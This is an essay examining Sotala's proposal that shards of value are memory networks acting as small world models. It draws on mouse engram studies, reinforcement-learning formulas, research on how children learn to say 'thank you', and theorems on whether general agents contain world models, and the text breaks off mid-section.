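The physical trace of a memory, its engram, consists of the cells and connections that learning changed and whose reactivation brings the memory back. Experimenters can mark the neurons that are active while a mouse learns something and later switch them on or off. According to *Offline ensemble co-reactivation links memories across days* (2024), such experiments have shown that activity in these neurons is both necessary and sufficient for the mouse to recall what it learned. So the brain does contain things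 that roughly correspond to Sotala's memory networks.

Memories can overlap in the brain, though. Cai and colleagues (2016), in *A shared neural ensemble links distinct contextual memories encoded close in time*, found that when mice explored two places within hours of each other, many of the same hippocampal cells took part in both memories. *Compartmentalized dendritic plasticity in the mouse retrosplenial cortex links contextual memories* (2025) reports the same thing in the retrosplenial cortex, which is important for remembering places. Mice explored two places either five hours or seven days apart while miniature microscopes on their heads recorded the activity of 4,599 neurons. The groups of neurons active in the two places overlapped more when the visits were five hours apart.

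The usual explanation is that at any time some neurons are more excitable than others, and these are the most likely to join whatever memory is forming. If a second memory forms within a day, many of the same neurons are still excitable and join that one too.

This sharing affects what the animals do. *Human Memories Can Be Linked by Temporal Proximity* (2019) describes rodent experiments in which two places were harmless at first. Several days later, the animals received a shock in one of them and became afraid of the other too. *Offline ensemble co-reactivation links memories across days* found that memories can also become linked days after they form, if their cells become active together in a period after the later learning.

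These findings are especially awkward for Sotala's example. Adults teach children to say "thank you" when they hand them something, and often that something is juice. The child probably had some of her lessons in manners while she was holding a drink, or shortly before or after. If human memories form as mouse memories do, her juice memory and her thank-you memory are the sort of pair that would share cells. A child learning manners over many months is very different from a mouse exploring a box, so the findings may not apply to her. But the assumption that the two memories are physically separate needs evidence too, and Sotala doesn't give any.

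Two memories can share cells and still be largely independent. Yokose and colleagues (2017), in *Overlapping memory trace indispensable for linking, but not recalling, individual memories*, gave mice two unpleasant memories, one of a taste and one of a sound. The mice learned to freeze at the sound. After they had repeatedly recalled the two memories together, the taste alone could also make them freeze, and the memories shared more cells than before. When the experimenters silenced the shared cells, the taste no longer made the mice freeze, but they could still recall each memory on its own.

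In *Synapse-specific representation of the identity of overlapping memory engrams*, Abdou and colleagues (2018) studied mice with two fear memories that shared cells in the amygdala, a brain structure important for fear. By weakening the synapses (connections between neurons) that belonged to one memory, they could impair that memory without affecting the other. Two memories can therefore share cells and still be distinct, because each depends on different connections to those cells.

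### Regions, cells or connections

What Sotala's second premise amounts to depends on what he means by "physically separate".

He might mean that different memories are stored in different regions of the brain, which is unlikely to be true in general. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed across multiple brain regions* (Roy et al., 2022) found traces of one fear memory in many parts of the mouse brain. Activating the traces in several regions together brought the memory back more strongly than activating the trace in one. If the juice memory and the thank-you memory are each spread out like this, they probably share many regions. They may still involve those regions to different degrees, since the juice memory presumably involves taste more and the thank-you memory speech.

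He might instead mean that different memories use different cells, which is true to a varying extent. Memories that form a week apart tend to share fewer cells than memories that form on the same day, and recall can increase the number of cells two memories share. A memory doesn't always keep the same cells either. The 2025 study of the retrosplenial cortex found that when a mouse visited the same place twice, seven days apart, the active neurons differed substantially between visits, though less than they did between two different places. This matters to Sotala because he identifies a shard by identifying a network. If the cells that store the juice memory gradually change, he has to say what makes it the same network from one week to the next, and the obvious answer is that it still stores the same memory. But then we identify the network by the content of the memory rather than its location.

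The premise is most plausible as a claim about connections. The juice memory and the thank-you memory would then be separate in the sense that each depends on some synapses that the other doesn't need. Experience could strengthen or weaken one while leaving the other mostly unchanged, even if they shared many cells. This may well be enough for Sotala to treat them as two networks.

However, this is much less separation than the phrase "physically disparate" suggests, and it isn't the kind of isolation that Turner doubted shards have. Even if the synapses of two memories can change independently, the memories might be hard to use independently, because recalling the taste of juice activates some of the cells that also store the child's lessons in manners. In the mice, shared cells allowed recall of one memory to trigger the response that belonged to the other.

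## What makes something one shard

Suppose the child's juice memory and her thank-you memory share many cells but depend on different connections, as some pairs of fear memories do in mice. Whether they are one shard or two depends on how you count. People who write about shard theory count in three ways, and they often switch between them without saying so.

### Place, history and aim

Under Sotala's rule, two influences on a choice belong to the same shard if the same physically separate network of neurons stores both. The network must also count for or against some action.

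Some shard theorists have come close to this. In an overview of the theory written with feedback from Pope and colleagues, David Udell describes shards as subcircuits of a neural network, and suggests that a person's shards together make up most or all of the neocortex, the largest part of the cortex. But he also says that shards may connect to one another and share feature detectors (the parts that respond to something in particular, such as a red disc), so different shards may overlap in the brain.

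Pope and Turner assign two computations to the same shard if similar reinforcement events built them. When a reader took shards to be predictions of reward, one of the two replied in the comments that his cake-shard exists because of past rewards that involved cake, and that shards usually don't predict reward at all. Udell also uses reinforcement history to explain how small parts join into a larger shard. In Udell's example, a baby's crying brings a lollipop close enough for her to reach, and the sugar then strengthens both the crying and the reaching.

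If shards are counted by aim, two influences belong to the same shard when they steer towards the same kind of outcome. Almost everyone names shards by their aims, though hardly anyone defines them that way. Udell, for example, writes of an egotistical shard and an alcoholic shard. He also suggests that each shard represents one term of a person's utility function, which ranks possible worlds and is far too big for a brain to store whole.

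Pope and Turner reject counting shards by aim. The subshards of one shard can steer towards different kinds of future. In their example, a person's family shard might contain one subshard that steers towards futures where the family is happy and another that steers towards making the person's mother proud. A later reply from their side describes subshards as computations that past reinforcement shaped and that *often* steer towards whatever reinforced them. So subshards with a shared history often share an aim, but the shared aim isn't what makes them one shard.

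They don't always keep to this, though. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Pope described an AI agent that had learned to solve mazes where the cheese was always in the top right. He said it had ended up with two contextual influences on its decisions, one towards nearby cheese and one towards the top right when no cheese was near. Turner has cited the same agent as evidence that real systems develop several shards. But the agent's training rewards all came from reaching cheese in the top right, and those rewards produced both influences. They therefore look like one shard by history, and are two only if you count by aim or by the context in which each is active.

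### Six hard cases

The choice of rule makes a difference even to very simple examples.

| Case | By place | By history | By aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juice drunk on two different days | Two, if the memories lie apart | One | One |
| One memory of a grandmother handing over juice, which favours both drinking and thanking | One | Probably two | Two |
| A grabbing reflex with no recalled episode | None | Part of the juice-shard | Part of the juice-shard, if a reflex can have an aim |
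| Being told once that the juice is spoiled | One new shard | No new shard | Part of a shard for avoiding illness |
| The family shard | Probably several | One | At least two |
| The urge to eat a doughnut | One for each network that favours eating it | Depends on which rewards built the urge | Depends on what would satisfy it |

Counting shards by place gives too many for juice drunk on different days. In mice, memories tend to share fewer cells the further apart in time they form. If the same is true of the child, the number of her juice-shards depends partly on how far apart her drinks were, and a child who has juice every Sunday for a year could have 52. She may remember many different drinks, but it seems wrong to say that she has 52 values about juice.

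Sotala could reply that all these memories form one network, as the child's many lessons in manners do in his example. But he needs a reason for grouping some memories together and not others. If the reason is that they are all about juice, he is counting by content rather than by place.

If sharing any cells were enough to make two memories part of the same shard, there would be too few shards. Monday's memories may share cells with Tuesday's, and Tuesday's with Wednesday's, so a whole childhood could be a single shard.

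The grandmother example shows more simply how counting shards by place can give too few. The child has one memory of the afternoon, which counts in favour of both drinking the juice and saying "thank you", so counting by place gives one shard. But the two influences can conflict, since she can't drink and speak at the same time. Pope and Turner introduced bidding between shards to explain how a person settles conflicts like this. Bidding between shards can't settle this one if both influences belong to the same shard.

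History gives the more natural answer here, because sugar rewarded the drinking and the grandmother's approval rewarded the thanking. But that answer isn't quite secure, because Udell suggests that the inborn method of credit assignment might strengthen every computation that began in the last 30 seconds. If the child says "thank you", sees her grandmother smile and takes a sip within that time, the sugar would strengthen the thanking as well as the drinking. Only later occasions, such as thanking someone for a toy or drinking juice alone, would separate the two.

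Credit assignment this crude would also strengthen random twitches. Udell expects most of them to fade because they don't reliably lead to reward, but he thinks some could survive as tics. A tic strengthened by sugar would share its history of reinforcement with the grabbing reflex, so by Pope and Turner's definition it would seem to be part of the juice-shard, even though it wouldn't help the child get juice.

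The grabbing reflex is easy for them to classify, since it was their first example of a subshard. If shards are distinguished by place, the reflex isn't a shard at all, unless Sotala counts its wiring as a memory. If they are distinguished by aim, the answer depends on what counts as an aim. The reflex reliably ends with a pouch in the child's hand, but she doesn't have to represent that outcome for the reflex to work.

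#### The spoiled juice

An adult tells the child that today's juice is spoiled, and she leaves it alone. She has never drunk spoiled juice, so she can't have learned this from a reward or penalty for drinking it. Sotala can easily explain her choice, because she has a new memory that counts against drinking, and he requires nothing more of a shard.

Pope and Turner would presumably say that the warning has changed her world model. She now predicts that the juice will make her ill, and a shard formed by earlier stomach aches bids against drinking it. This seems right for a child who has had stomach aches, but if she has never been ill, it is harder to see which shard would bid against the juice.

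Pope's remarks on AXRP suggest two answers. First, a dog eventually finds a sound rewarding if it regularly comes before a treat, and an alarmed tone of voice could have become a penalty for the child in the same way. Second, Pope thinks parts of the brain assess a person's thoughts and reward them directly, regardless of what happens in the outside world. If those parts can also penalise thoughts, just thinking about drinking spoiled juice could be a reinforcement event.

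Either answer would save the definition but make it very broad. If a tone of voice or a passing thought can be a reinforcement event, it is hard to think of any influence on a choice that didn't come from one, so counting shards by their history would exclude very little.

#### The doughnut

Pope and Turner say that the urge to eat a doughnut could come from a doughnut shard, a hedonic shard (one for pleasure in general) or a social shard. The person does the same thing in each case, so you can't tell which shard caused the urge by watching them eat.

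Settling it by history would require knowing which past rewards built the urge, and nobody has a record of those. Counting by aim at least suggests a test. You could offer her some chocolate instead, and if that satisfied her just as well, the urge was probably hedonic. If the urge disappeared whenever her friends weren't eating, it was probably social. If you counted by place, you could find the cells involved, but you still wouldn't know which of the three names to give them.

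Context can also help tell influences apart. On AXRP, Pope discussed people who keep Oreos out of sight to avoid temptation. Someone with fixed values for Oreos and fitness could weigh them up and would have no reason to hide the packet. The behaviour makes more sense if one influence is active when the person thinks about her health and another when she sees an Oreo. This is decent evidence that the influences are different, but it doesn't show whether they are two shards or two parts of one.

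### How similar is similar?

Counting by history does rather well on these cases, but it depends heavily on the word "similar".

Suppose a child has enjoyed juice at home, juice at a party, cake at a party and cake in a café, and that two of these events are similar if they share the food or the setting. Juice at home is similar to juice at the party, which is similar to cake at the party, which is similar to cake in the café. But juice at home and cake at the party share neither food nor setting.

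The number of shards these rewards built depends on how the events behind a shard must be related. If a chain of similarities is enough, there is one shard. If every event must be similar to every other, there could be two, one for juice and one for cake, or three, for juice at home, treats at parties and cake in cafés. Pope and Turner's definition gives no reason to prefer any of these counts, and a different standard of similarity would change them.

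A dispute in the comments raised the same problem. To show that shard theory can't explain just anything, Pope and Turner had made up a shard that makes people timid around sunflowers, and said that it doesn't exist because no past reinforcement would have built it. A reader was less sure, because sunflowers resemble other pleasant things, such as calm countryside. An author asked how a history like that would produce timidity, and the reader suggested that it could make people timid in nature generally, with sunflowers as a strong symbol of nature. The definition gives no way to rule out this far-fetched suggestion, because it leaves open how far similarity extends.

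Aims have a similar problem. We could say the child wants this juice, sweet drinks, or something nice. The more broadly we describe her aim, the fewer shards we count.

#### The authors' replies

Readers noticed early on that the theory lacked a precise definition. One commenter on the 2022 post assumed that a shard was a group of neurons, and asked how many neurons it had, whether the number changed, how often they fired together and whether a neuron could move from one shard to another. The commenter thought that answering these questions would require a mathematical description of shards. An author's reply addressed the comment's point about the heritability of biases but not the questions about neurons.

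In December 2022 a generally sympathetic critic repeated the complaint, saying they knew of no very precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding the shards in a given agent. They were unsure how to identify shards even by introspection. They recommended working out a formal definition, even a toy one, and looking for shards in small trained networks.

Turner's explanation of the name doesn't help much with counting shards. He compared shards of value to crystals, which have many facets and can grow. But it's usually easier to see where a crystal ends than where a shard does.

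Pope came closest to addressing the issue on AXRP. Daniel Filan, the host, asked whether the same shard can both suggest plans and judge them. In the child's case, something makes her think of drinking juice, and something makes her prefer it to the other things she thinks of. Pope said that these might be different shards, or different versions of one underlying shard, and that he had no evidence for preferring one description to another.

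This is a reasonable thing to say about a young theory, but it leaves unclear what kind of evidence is missing. It would be useful to know what experiment, if any, could show whether the child has one juice-shard or two. If none could, the number of shards is a matter of convention, and the only facts are which influences exist and how they depend on one another.

Turner later wrote that he got stuck and burned out before getting past the introductory material, and decided to pursue empirical results instead. The work on the maze agent was one result. No formal definition seems to have become standard by 2026.

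This matters less for Pope and Turner than for Sotala. Their story about the baby works just as well if the juice-shard has vague boundaries, since it only requires that reward strengthened certain influences. Sotala says that *each* physically separate network is its own shard, so he needs to be able to tell where one network stops and the next begins.

He has himself expressed doubts about this kind of counting. In a later discussion of subagents, the interacting parts in his own model of the mind, he said that the concept may not match the mind's natural divisions, and that how often a subagent is active depends on where you draw its boundaries. If the same is true of shards, there may be no fact about the child that makes her juice memory one shard rather than half of one.

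### What an experimenter could locate

Counting by place has the advantage that experimenters know where to look. If a mouse had learned that a certain spout gave sweet water, they could silence the cells that store that memory and see whether the mouse still went to the spout. They wouldn't need to know anything else about the mouse's past.

Counting shards by their history requires a record of past rewards. A laboratory can keep one for a mouse and a programmer for an artificial agent, but no one has kept one for a child. Even with a complete record, you would still have to work out which computations each reward had strengthened. A perfect scan of the child's brain might show every connection that influences whether she drinks, but not whether sugar or praise had strengthened each one.

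So Sotala's rule could make a rather abstract theory testable in the laboratory. But the mouse experiment would show only that the silenced cells help bring the mouse to the spout, not that they form exactly one shard. Silencing half of them might weaken the behaviour by half, and each half would then count in favour of going to the spout. By Sotala's rule, whether they are one shard or two depends on whether the halves are physically separate, which is a matter of degree.

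### Memory networks as parts of shards

Sotala allows that the juice memory may be only an important component of a shard, which suggests a way to combine the two approaches. Memory networks could be subshards, or parts of subshards, and a shared history could group them into shards. Experimenters could then look for the parts by location without claiming that each one is a whole shard.

This resolves several of the hard cases. After a year of Sundays, the child has up to 52 juice memories but only one juice-shard. The grabbing reflex can belong to that shard without being a memory. A person's family shard can include one network that favours making her mother proud and others that favour different things. The afternoon with the grandmother is a little awkward because a single memory now belongs to two shards, but Pope and Turner's definition doesn't forbid shards to overlap.

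But with this repair, Sotala would have to give up the claim that each separate network is its own shard. He also could no longer say that shards are only world models, because the reflex is part of the juice-shard too. The world models of different shards would not always be separate either, since the juice-shard and the politeness-shard would both contain the memory of the grandmother. And two memories within the juice-shard might lie as far apart as the juice memory and the thank-you memory do.

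Grouping computations by their reinforcement history also causes a problem. In Pope and Turner's account, prediction error builds the child's knowledge and reward builds her shards. Her memory that the juice was sweet is knowledge. Reward may have strengthened the connection through which that memory leads her to drink, but if it played no part in forming the memory, then by their definition the connection is part of the juice-shard and the memory isn't.

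The warning about spoiled juice is an even clearer example. It is the sort of memory Sotala has in mind, since it concerns one small part of the world and counts against an action. Yet if no reinforcement event helped to build it, it isn't even part of a shard by Pope and Turner's definition. To count such memories as parts of shards, Sotala would have to show that reward helps to form them, or drop the requirement that reinforcement built every part of a shard.

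## When a memory is a world model

Sotala's argument also requires memory networks to be miniature world models, however we count shards. A world model has to predict something, but a memory could help a child get juice without predicting anything. Whether the child's memory is a world model therefore depends on what she has stored.

### What to ask of a model

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that the human mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to anticipate events. Sotala's miniature models sound much like Craik's, but to be models in that sense, they must also be usable for anticipating events. A photograph of a juice pouch is small and resembles the pouch, but you can't use it to find out what happens when you squeeze the pouch.

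Machine-learning researchers use the term for several different things, and *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) points out that it has no precise definition. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose criteria that an experimenter could test. One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera. A network turns each picture into internal activity, and then turns that activity into commands for the motors. If a simple calculation on the internal activity gives the robot's position on a floor plan, the network contains a world model in their sense:

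*m*(*w*) = *g*(*f*(*c*(*w*)))

Here *w* is the state of the real room, *c*(*w*) is the camera's picture of it, *f* is the first part of the network and *g* is the simple calculation. The output of *g* has to match *m*(*w*), the robot's true position on the floor plan. If *g* could be as complicated as you liked, it might compute the position by itself, and you would learn little about the network.

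Li and colleagues add conditions that exclude trivial cases. The model is *learned* only if no equally simple calculation gives the position directly from the picture. It is *emergent* only if you can't easily read the position off the motor commands. It is *causal* if the network's output depends on it in the right way. Their example of a causal model comes from a network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network produced negative text when experimenters held that neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one.

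A model can also be *local*, meaning that it works only in some situations. Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most we can hope to find in a general-purpose system. This helps Sotala's case, because his juice memory only has to cover juice.

But these criteria concern the state of the world. Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to later work, and the sweet taste is an effect of licking the juice. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition that suits this case better. It defines a world model as an approximation, within some bounded error, of the probability that a given action in a given situation leads to a given result. It makes sense to combine the two standards. If the juice memory is a world model, it should contain the result of licking, and the child's choices should depend on that content.

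### Three ways to remember the juice

The child could have learned what licking leads to. In reinforcement learning this is a *transition*:

*T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*)

This is the probability that action *a* in situation *s* leads to situation *s′*. If *T*(sweet taste | juice in hand, lick) is 0.95, she expects a sweet taste 19 times out of 20. The number doesn't favour licking by itself. To choose, she also needs *R*(*s′*), which is how good each result is:

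value of *a* in *s* = the sum, over every possible *s′*, of *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × *R*(*s′*)

In an example from *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, an action has a 40% chance of leading to a state worth 10, so that state adds 4 to the action's value. The rewards (*R*) can change while the transition probabilities (*T*) stay the same. For example, *Goals and Habits in the Brain* notes that water is worth more to someone who is thirsty.

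Alternatively, she could have stored a *cached value*, which is an estimate of how good an action is with no record of what it leads to. The usual way of learning one is to move the estimate *Q* part of the way towards a target, which *Generalizable Episodic Memory for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives as the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *η* × [*r* + *γ* × max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

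Here *r* is the reward, *γ* is the discount on later rewards, and *η* sets how far each experience moves the estimate. Suppose every sip brings a reward of 1, nothing good follows it, and *η* is one half. The estimate then rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and keeps getting closer to 1. It doesn't record that the juice was sweet, and a warm bath could produce the same number.

Finally, she could have stored an episode. Lengyel and Dayan, in *Hippocampal Contributions to Control*, argue that it can make sense to act on the memory of a single occasion. In their simple model, an agent that receives more reward than it expected stores the sequence of situations and actions that led there. When it next finds itself in one of those situations, it repeats what it did. If several sequences apply, it follows the one that brought the most reward. *Model-Free Episodic Control* (2016) describes a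 version that keeps only a number for each action. *Two-Memory Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the rule for updating it:

*E*(*s*, *a*) ← the larger of *E*(*s*, *a*) and *G*

*G* is the total discounted reward from that moment to the end of the episode, so *E* is the best result so far. Suppose nine drinks of juice were worth 1 each and the tenth, at a birthday party, was worth 5. The average is 1.4, but *E* is 5. If biscuits are always worth 2, a child who goes by averages picks a biscuit, but one who goes by *E* picks juice every time.

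These memories differ in the questions a child could answer with them:

| Question | Transition | Cached value | Best result so far | Whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What will happen if I lick the juice? | Probably a sweet taste | No answer | No answer | A sweet taste, if today is like last time |
| Should I lick it or leave it? | Depends on how good each result is | Compare the two averages | Compare the two best results | Lick it, if it went well last time |
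| How could I taste something sweet? | Look for actions that lead there | No answer | No answer | Look for episodes that ended there |
| The juice is usually behind me, but I just saw someone move it. Should I turn round? | No | Yes, until turning has failed a few times | Yes | Yes, unless another episode fits better |

The last question separates them most clearly. A child who uses transitions can change one prediction and plan again. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* explains that a child who uses a cached value can't adjust until she experiences the consequences herself. If turning round was worth 1 and now brings nothing, her estimate falls to 0.5 after one failure and 0.25 after two. A child who relies on her best result so far would keep turning round until she forgot it, because that value never falls. In a related test, experimenters change what an outcome is worth to an animal.

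Only the transition is clearly a world model. The cached value and the best result so far are both estimates of reward, so they predict something, but a child with only these numbers couldn't say what she was about to taste.

### Where the whole episode fits

Memories of whole episodes are harder to classify. Lengyel and Dayan think an agent that uses them is best described as goal-directed, because what it recalls includes the outcome. They add that this makes the agent difficult to distinguish from a planner by its behaviour.

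With enough episodes, the child could even work out a transition by counting:

*T*(sweet taste | juice in hand, lick) ≈ the number of times licking juice tasted sweet ÷ the number of times she licked juice

Lengyel and Dayan consider such a method, in which someone recalls every episode close to the present case and gives the closest ones the most weight. This would build a statistical model of the world at the moment of choice. But they find the method psychologically implausible, because effects such as priming make it very hard to recall several closely related episodes, let alone an unbiased selection.

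If the child chose this way, her world model would be the collection of episodes and whatever process compares and combines them. One episode would be a data point. After a single sip, the formula gives 1 ÷ 1, so she would be certain that juice is sweet. But she makes this prediction only if she treats today's pouch as similar to last week's, and the memory of last week's sip doesn't include that judgement.

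If Sotala's juice memory is a transition, it is a world model with one entry, but it doesn't favour licking on its own. If it is a cached value, it favours licking but no longer records the sweetness, so it doesn't model anything Sotala mentions. He needs a single memory that both models part of the world and counts for or against an action. Of these readings, only a memory of the whole episode could plausibly do both, provided it includes how nice the juice was as well as how it tasted. That is also the natural reading for someone who started from Shadlen and Shohamy, since they write about people recalling what it was like to eat a snack.

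Lengyel and Dayan's simulations suggest that such a memory would be most useful when an agent has little experience and planning is difficult. The simulations used small decision trees with four possible actions at each step. They compared an agent that replayed its best episodes with one that planned from a learned model but made errors in its calculations. With little experience, the episodic agent earned more reward. Its lead lasted longer when each action had more possible outcomes, which made planning harder. But it hardly improved with practice, and the planner overtook it. Because Lengyel and Dayan set the size of the planner's errors by hand, the simulations show that episodes can be the better guide early on, but they don't show that brains use episodes this way.

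If children are like these agents, a child who has had one sip of juice may rely on the memory of that sip, while a child who has had hundreds may rely on a general expectation that juice is sweet, or on a habit. Sotala's phrase "the memory that juice tastes sweet" could refer to any of these, and some are better candidates for world models than others.

### Shards as habits

One machine-learning researcher, who had at first found shard theory confusing, came to read shards as cached behaviours. On this reading, a shard is a fairly independent part of a network that produces some behaviour which reward has strengthened. It becomes active when the present situation resembles earlier ones that led to reward. The active shards then push for different actions, and a final step turns their pushes into probabilities. A common choice for that step is the softmax function:

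probability of *a* in *s* = exp(*z*(*s*, *a*)) ÷ the sum of exp(*z*(*s*, *b*)) over every available action *b*

Here *z*(*s*, *a*) is the total push towards action *a*. Suppose the juice-shard pushes towards drinking with strength 2, and a politeness-shard pushes towards saying "thank you" with strength 1. If these are the only options, the child drinks first 73% of the time.

This makes shards cached *policies*, which specify how likely each action is in each situation, rather than cached values, which estimate reward. If we add 5 to both pushes, she still drinks first 73% of the time, because only the difference between them matters. If the numbers were estimates of reward, adding 5 to each would mean she expected far more from both actions. With learning, a cached value settles near the average reward, whereas repeated rewards can keep making a push stronger, because a push has no correct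 value to settle at.

The policy reading fits Pope and Turner's view that shards usually don't predict reward, and it describes the baby's grabbing reflex and her habit of turning round very well. But it is further from Sotala's view than the cached-value reading is, because a push towards grabbing is neither true nor false, whereas you could at least test a cached value against the reward that arrives.

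The policy reading also leaves out the baby's later planning. A reflex uses the results of past learning directly, while a planner has to work something out on the spot. Pope and Turner's juice-shard includes both, so this reading describes only the shard's simpler parts.

The same researcher mentioned that a network's parts might instead compete over how to interpret the situation, and the network would then choose one action to suit the winning interpretation. These "perceptual shards" would be closer to small world models, since each would represent a way the world might be. But by Sotala's condition they wouldn't be shards, because they wouldn't push for actions.

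### How children learn to say "thank you"

The thank-you memory could well be a cached policy. Sotala treats it as a model of when people expect thanks, but when psychologists watched children learn to say "thank you", the process looked more like training in a routine.

*Hi, Thanks, and Goodbye* (Greif and Gleason, 1980) studied 22 children aged two to five. Each child came to a laboratory playroom twice, once with each parent. After half an hour of play, an assistant came in, greeted the child, handed over a present, paused, and later said goodbye. The children had 44 chances in total to say "thank you".

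The children said "thank you" without prompting only 7% of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time for "hi" and "goodbye". When they didn't thank the assistant unprompted, their parents told them to in 51% of cases, and 86% of the children who were told then did. The children therefore thanked the assistant on roughly half the visits, usually because a parent had just told them to. The older children were no more likely than the younger ones to use the three phrases unprompted.

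Nearly every prompt contained the word "say", and the children repeated what came after it almost exactly. None said "thanks a lot" or added anything of their own about the toy. One girl, aged two years and three months, said thank you for her toy to the door after the assistant had left. Greif and Gleason conclude that the children probably had no idea what the words meant. They compare this with "trick or treat", which children learn to say at the right moment long before they know it is a threat.

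Greif and Gleason suggest that "thank you" is harder than the other phrases because nobody says it first. A child can answer "hi" with "hi", but she has to recognise for herself that a present calls for thanks. So she has something to learn about the world, or at least about how to tell situations apart.

Other studies suggest that the laboratory figure may be low, but they don't suggest that parents rarely prompt. *The Spontaneous Use of Thank You by Preschoolers* reports that 37% of the children said "thank you" unprompted. Girls did so more than boys, and children from poorer families more than those from middle-income ones. *What's the magic word* (Gleason, Perlmann and Greif, 1984) examines dinners at home in eight families with preschool children. Polite phrases were common, and parents in six of the families used set prompts such as "What do you say?"

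#### Does the routine predict anything?

If the child has only learned to say "thank you" when someone gives her something, we can write her memory as a policy:

probability of saying "thank you", given a present = close to 1

This rule doesn't specify what happens next. To follow it, the child has to distinguish presents from other things. Even if that distinction counts as a tiny model of the situation, it fails Li and colleagues' condition for being emergent, because you can read it directly from her behaviour. She says "thank you" when she has detected a present and stays silent when she hasn't, so her output already contains everything the model would.

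The child could have learned more than this. If she behaves like the children in Greif and Gleason's study, and has noticed what her parents do, she could have stored a transition:

*T*(a parent tells me to say it | present, say nothing) = 0.51

That would be a prediction, and so would the expectation that her grandmother will smile if thanked. Psychologists use the word *script* for general knowledge of how a familiar event goes, such as a birthday party where the presents come before the cake. A script for receiving presents would include the giving, the thanks and the reaction to the thanks. It would be a world model because a child could use it to predict each step and what would happen if she left one out.

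The evidence doesn't show which of these a child has. In *The Spontaneous Use of Thank You by Preschoolers*, children thanked adults more often than other children. Perhaps they expected adults to care more, but they could also have had more training with adults. The girl who thanked the door seems not to have needed a listener's reaction, though she is only one child. A better test would be to have a child watch someone accept a present in silence and see whether she turns to the parent before the parent speaks, which would show that she anticipates the prompt.

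Chalfoun (2025) notes that English-speaking parents explicitly teach children to say both "please" and "thank you", and that "please" can help young children get what they ask for. A child who says "please" and receives juice has just seen one action lead to one result. When she says "thank you", she usually already has the juice, so she has less reason to learn what the words bring about.

The child in Sotala's example might therefore have a world model for juice but only a routine for saying thanks. She can behave politely without a model of what people expect, so the example doesn't show that memories of this kind are world models in general.

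### What a capable agent has to know

Even if many individual memories are only routines, a person who can do enough different things must have a world model somewhere. Richens and colleagues prove a similar result for artificial agents in a simplified world with finitely many states, where the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities of each action's results never change.

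You give the agent a goal, such as reaching a certain state, or a sequence of such subgoals. The number of subgoals in the sequence is the goal's depth, *n*. You can also give it a choice of sequences, in which case completing any one of them is enough. The agent is competent if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best chance anyone could have. Then, Richens and colleagues show, you can use its choices alone to estimate the probability *p* that any action in any state leads to any other state, with an error of at most

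√[2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose a faulty straw delivers juice on 70% of attempts, and we want to infer that rate from an agent that has learned to use the straw. We give the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press a red button and then get juice at most *k* times in ten attempts, or press a blue button and then get juice more than *k* times. A perfect agent presses whichever button gives it the better chance of meeting the goal.

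When *k* is 6, the agent presses blue, because the chance of more than six successes is 65%. When *k* is 7, it presses red, because the chance of at most seven is 62%. The switch at 7 out of 10 gives the estimate of 70%. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, so the theorem allows for an error. Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. If *δ* is 0.1, the estimate can be off by up to 0.15 at that depth, and by up to about 0.05 at depth 201. So an agent that is good at longer tasks must have more accurate information about its world, though it can still be ignorant of very rare events.

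Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The method's estimates were still fairly accurate on average, and they improved as the agents mastered longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their world and choose partly at random. This makes it more relevant to people, who do both, and to the policy reading of shards, in which a shard's push only makes an action more or less likely. The estimates are less accurate for random agents, and *δ* must be below one half. Cifuentes also shows that an agent needs to master far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

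#### Agents that look one step ahead

An important exception is an agent that only has to bring about the right state immediately after its first action. Richens and colleagues prove that you may be unable to learn anything about the probabilities from its choices, even if it does this perfectly. The agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely. A baby can reach for a pouch in front of her because reaching is her best option, whether it succeeds nine times in ten or only three.

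The grabbing reflex and the thank-you routine look like one-step policies of this sort, so the theorem gives no reason to think that either contains a world model. It also doesn't show that they lack one, because an agent may know more than its task requires. The child may know that licking leads to sweetness, but she could have learned to lick without knowing it.

More advanced shards don't clearly meet the conditions either. A shard for earning money on the stock market, like the one in the question that started Turner and Sotala's exchange, might support plans with many steps. But the proof works by giving an agent different goals and observing when its choice changes, and a shard that only pushes towards more money can't be given other goals. The theorem applies instead to the whole person, who can fetch juice for herself, hide it from her brother or swap it for a biscuit.

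Its conclusion is also weaker than its title may suggest. Richens and colleagues show that the agent's policy contains the information, but they say explicitly that this doesn't establish whether the agent uses it to plan. There are signs of planning inside some networks that nobody designed to plan, but that is separate evidence. Li and colleagues set a higher standard, because they look at how a system works as well as what it does. They point out that a program could predict every position in noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) by looking up the moves in a table, and they wouldn't call that a model of the game.

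The theorem allows very different arrangements inside the child. One general world model could inform all of her choices, as in Pope and Turner's story, or each of many memories could model its own small part of the world, as Sotala suggests. Or no single memory might model anything, and the information might exist only in how many habits fit together. The child would then have a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense, even though none of her shards did.

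## Whether predicting sweetness is the same as wanting it

Suppose the child's memory of the juice is a world model that predicts the juice will taste sweet when she licks it. If a shard is only a world model, that prediction should be enough to make her want the juice, and she should stop wanting it only if the prediction changes.

This makes the claim testable. If an animal can go from seeking something to avoiding it while its prediction stays the same, wanting must depend on more than the prediction. The child who pushes the juice away after too much cake was imagined, but experimenters have produced similar cases in rats and mice.

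### Predictions and weights

Reinforcement learning has a formula that keeps what an agent predicts apart from how much the agent cares about it:

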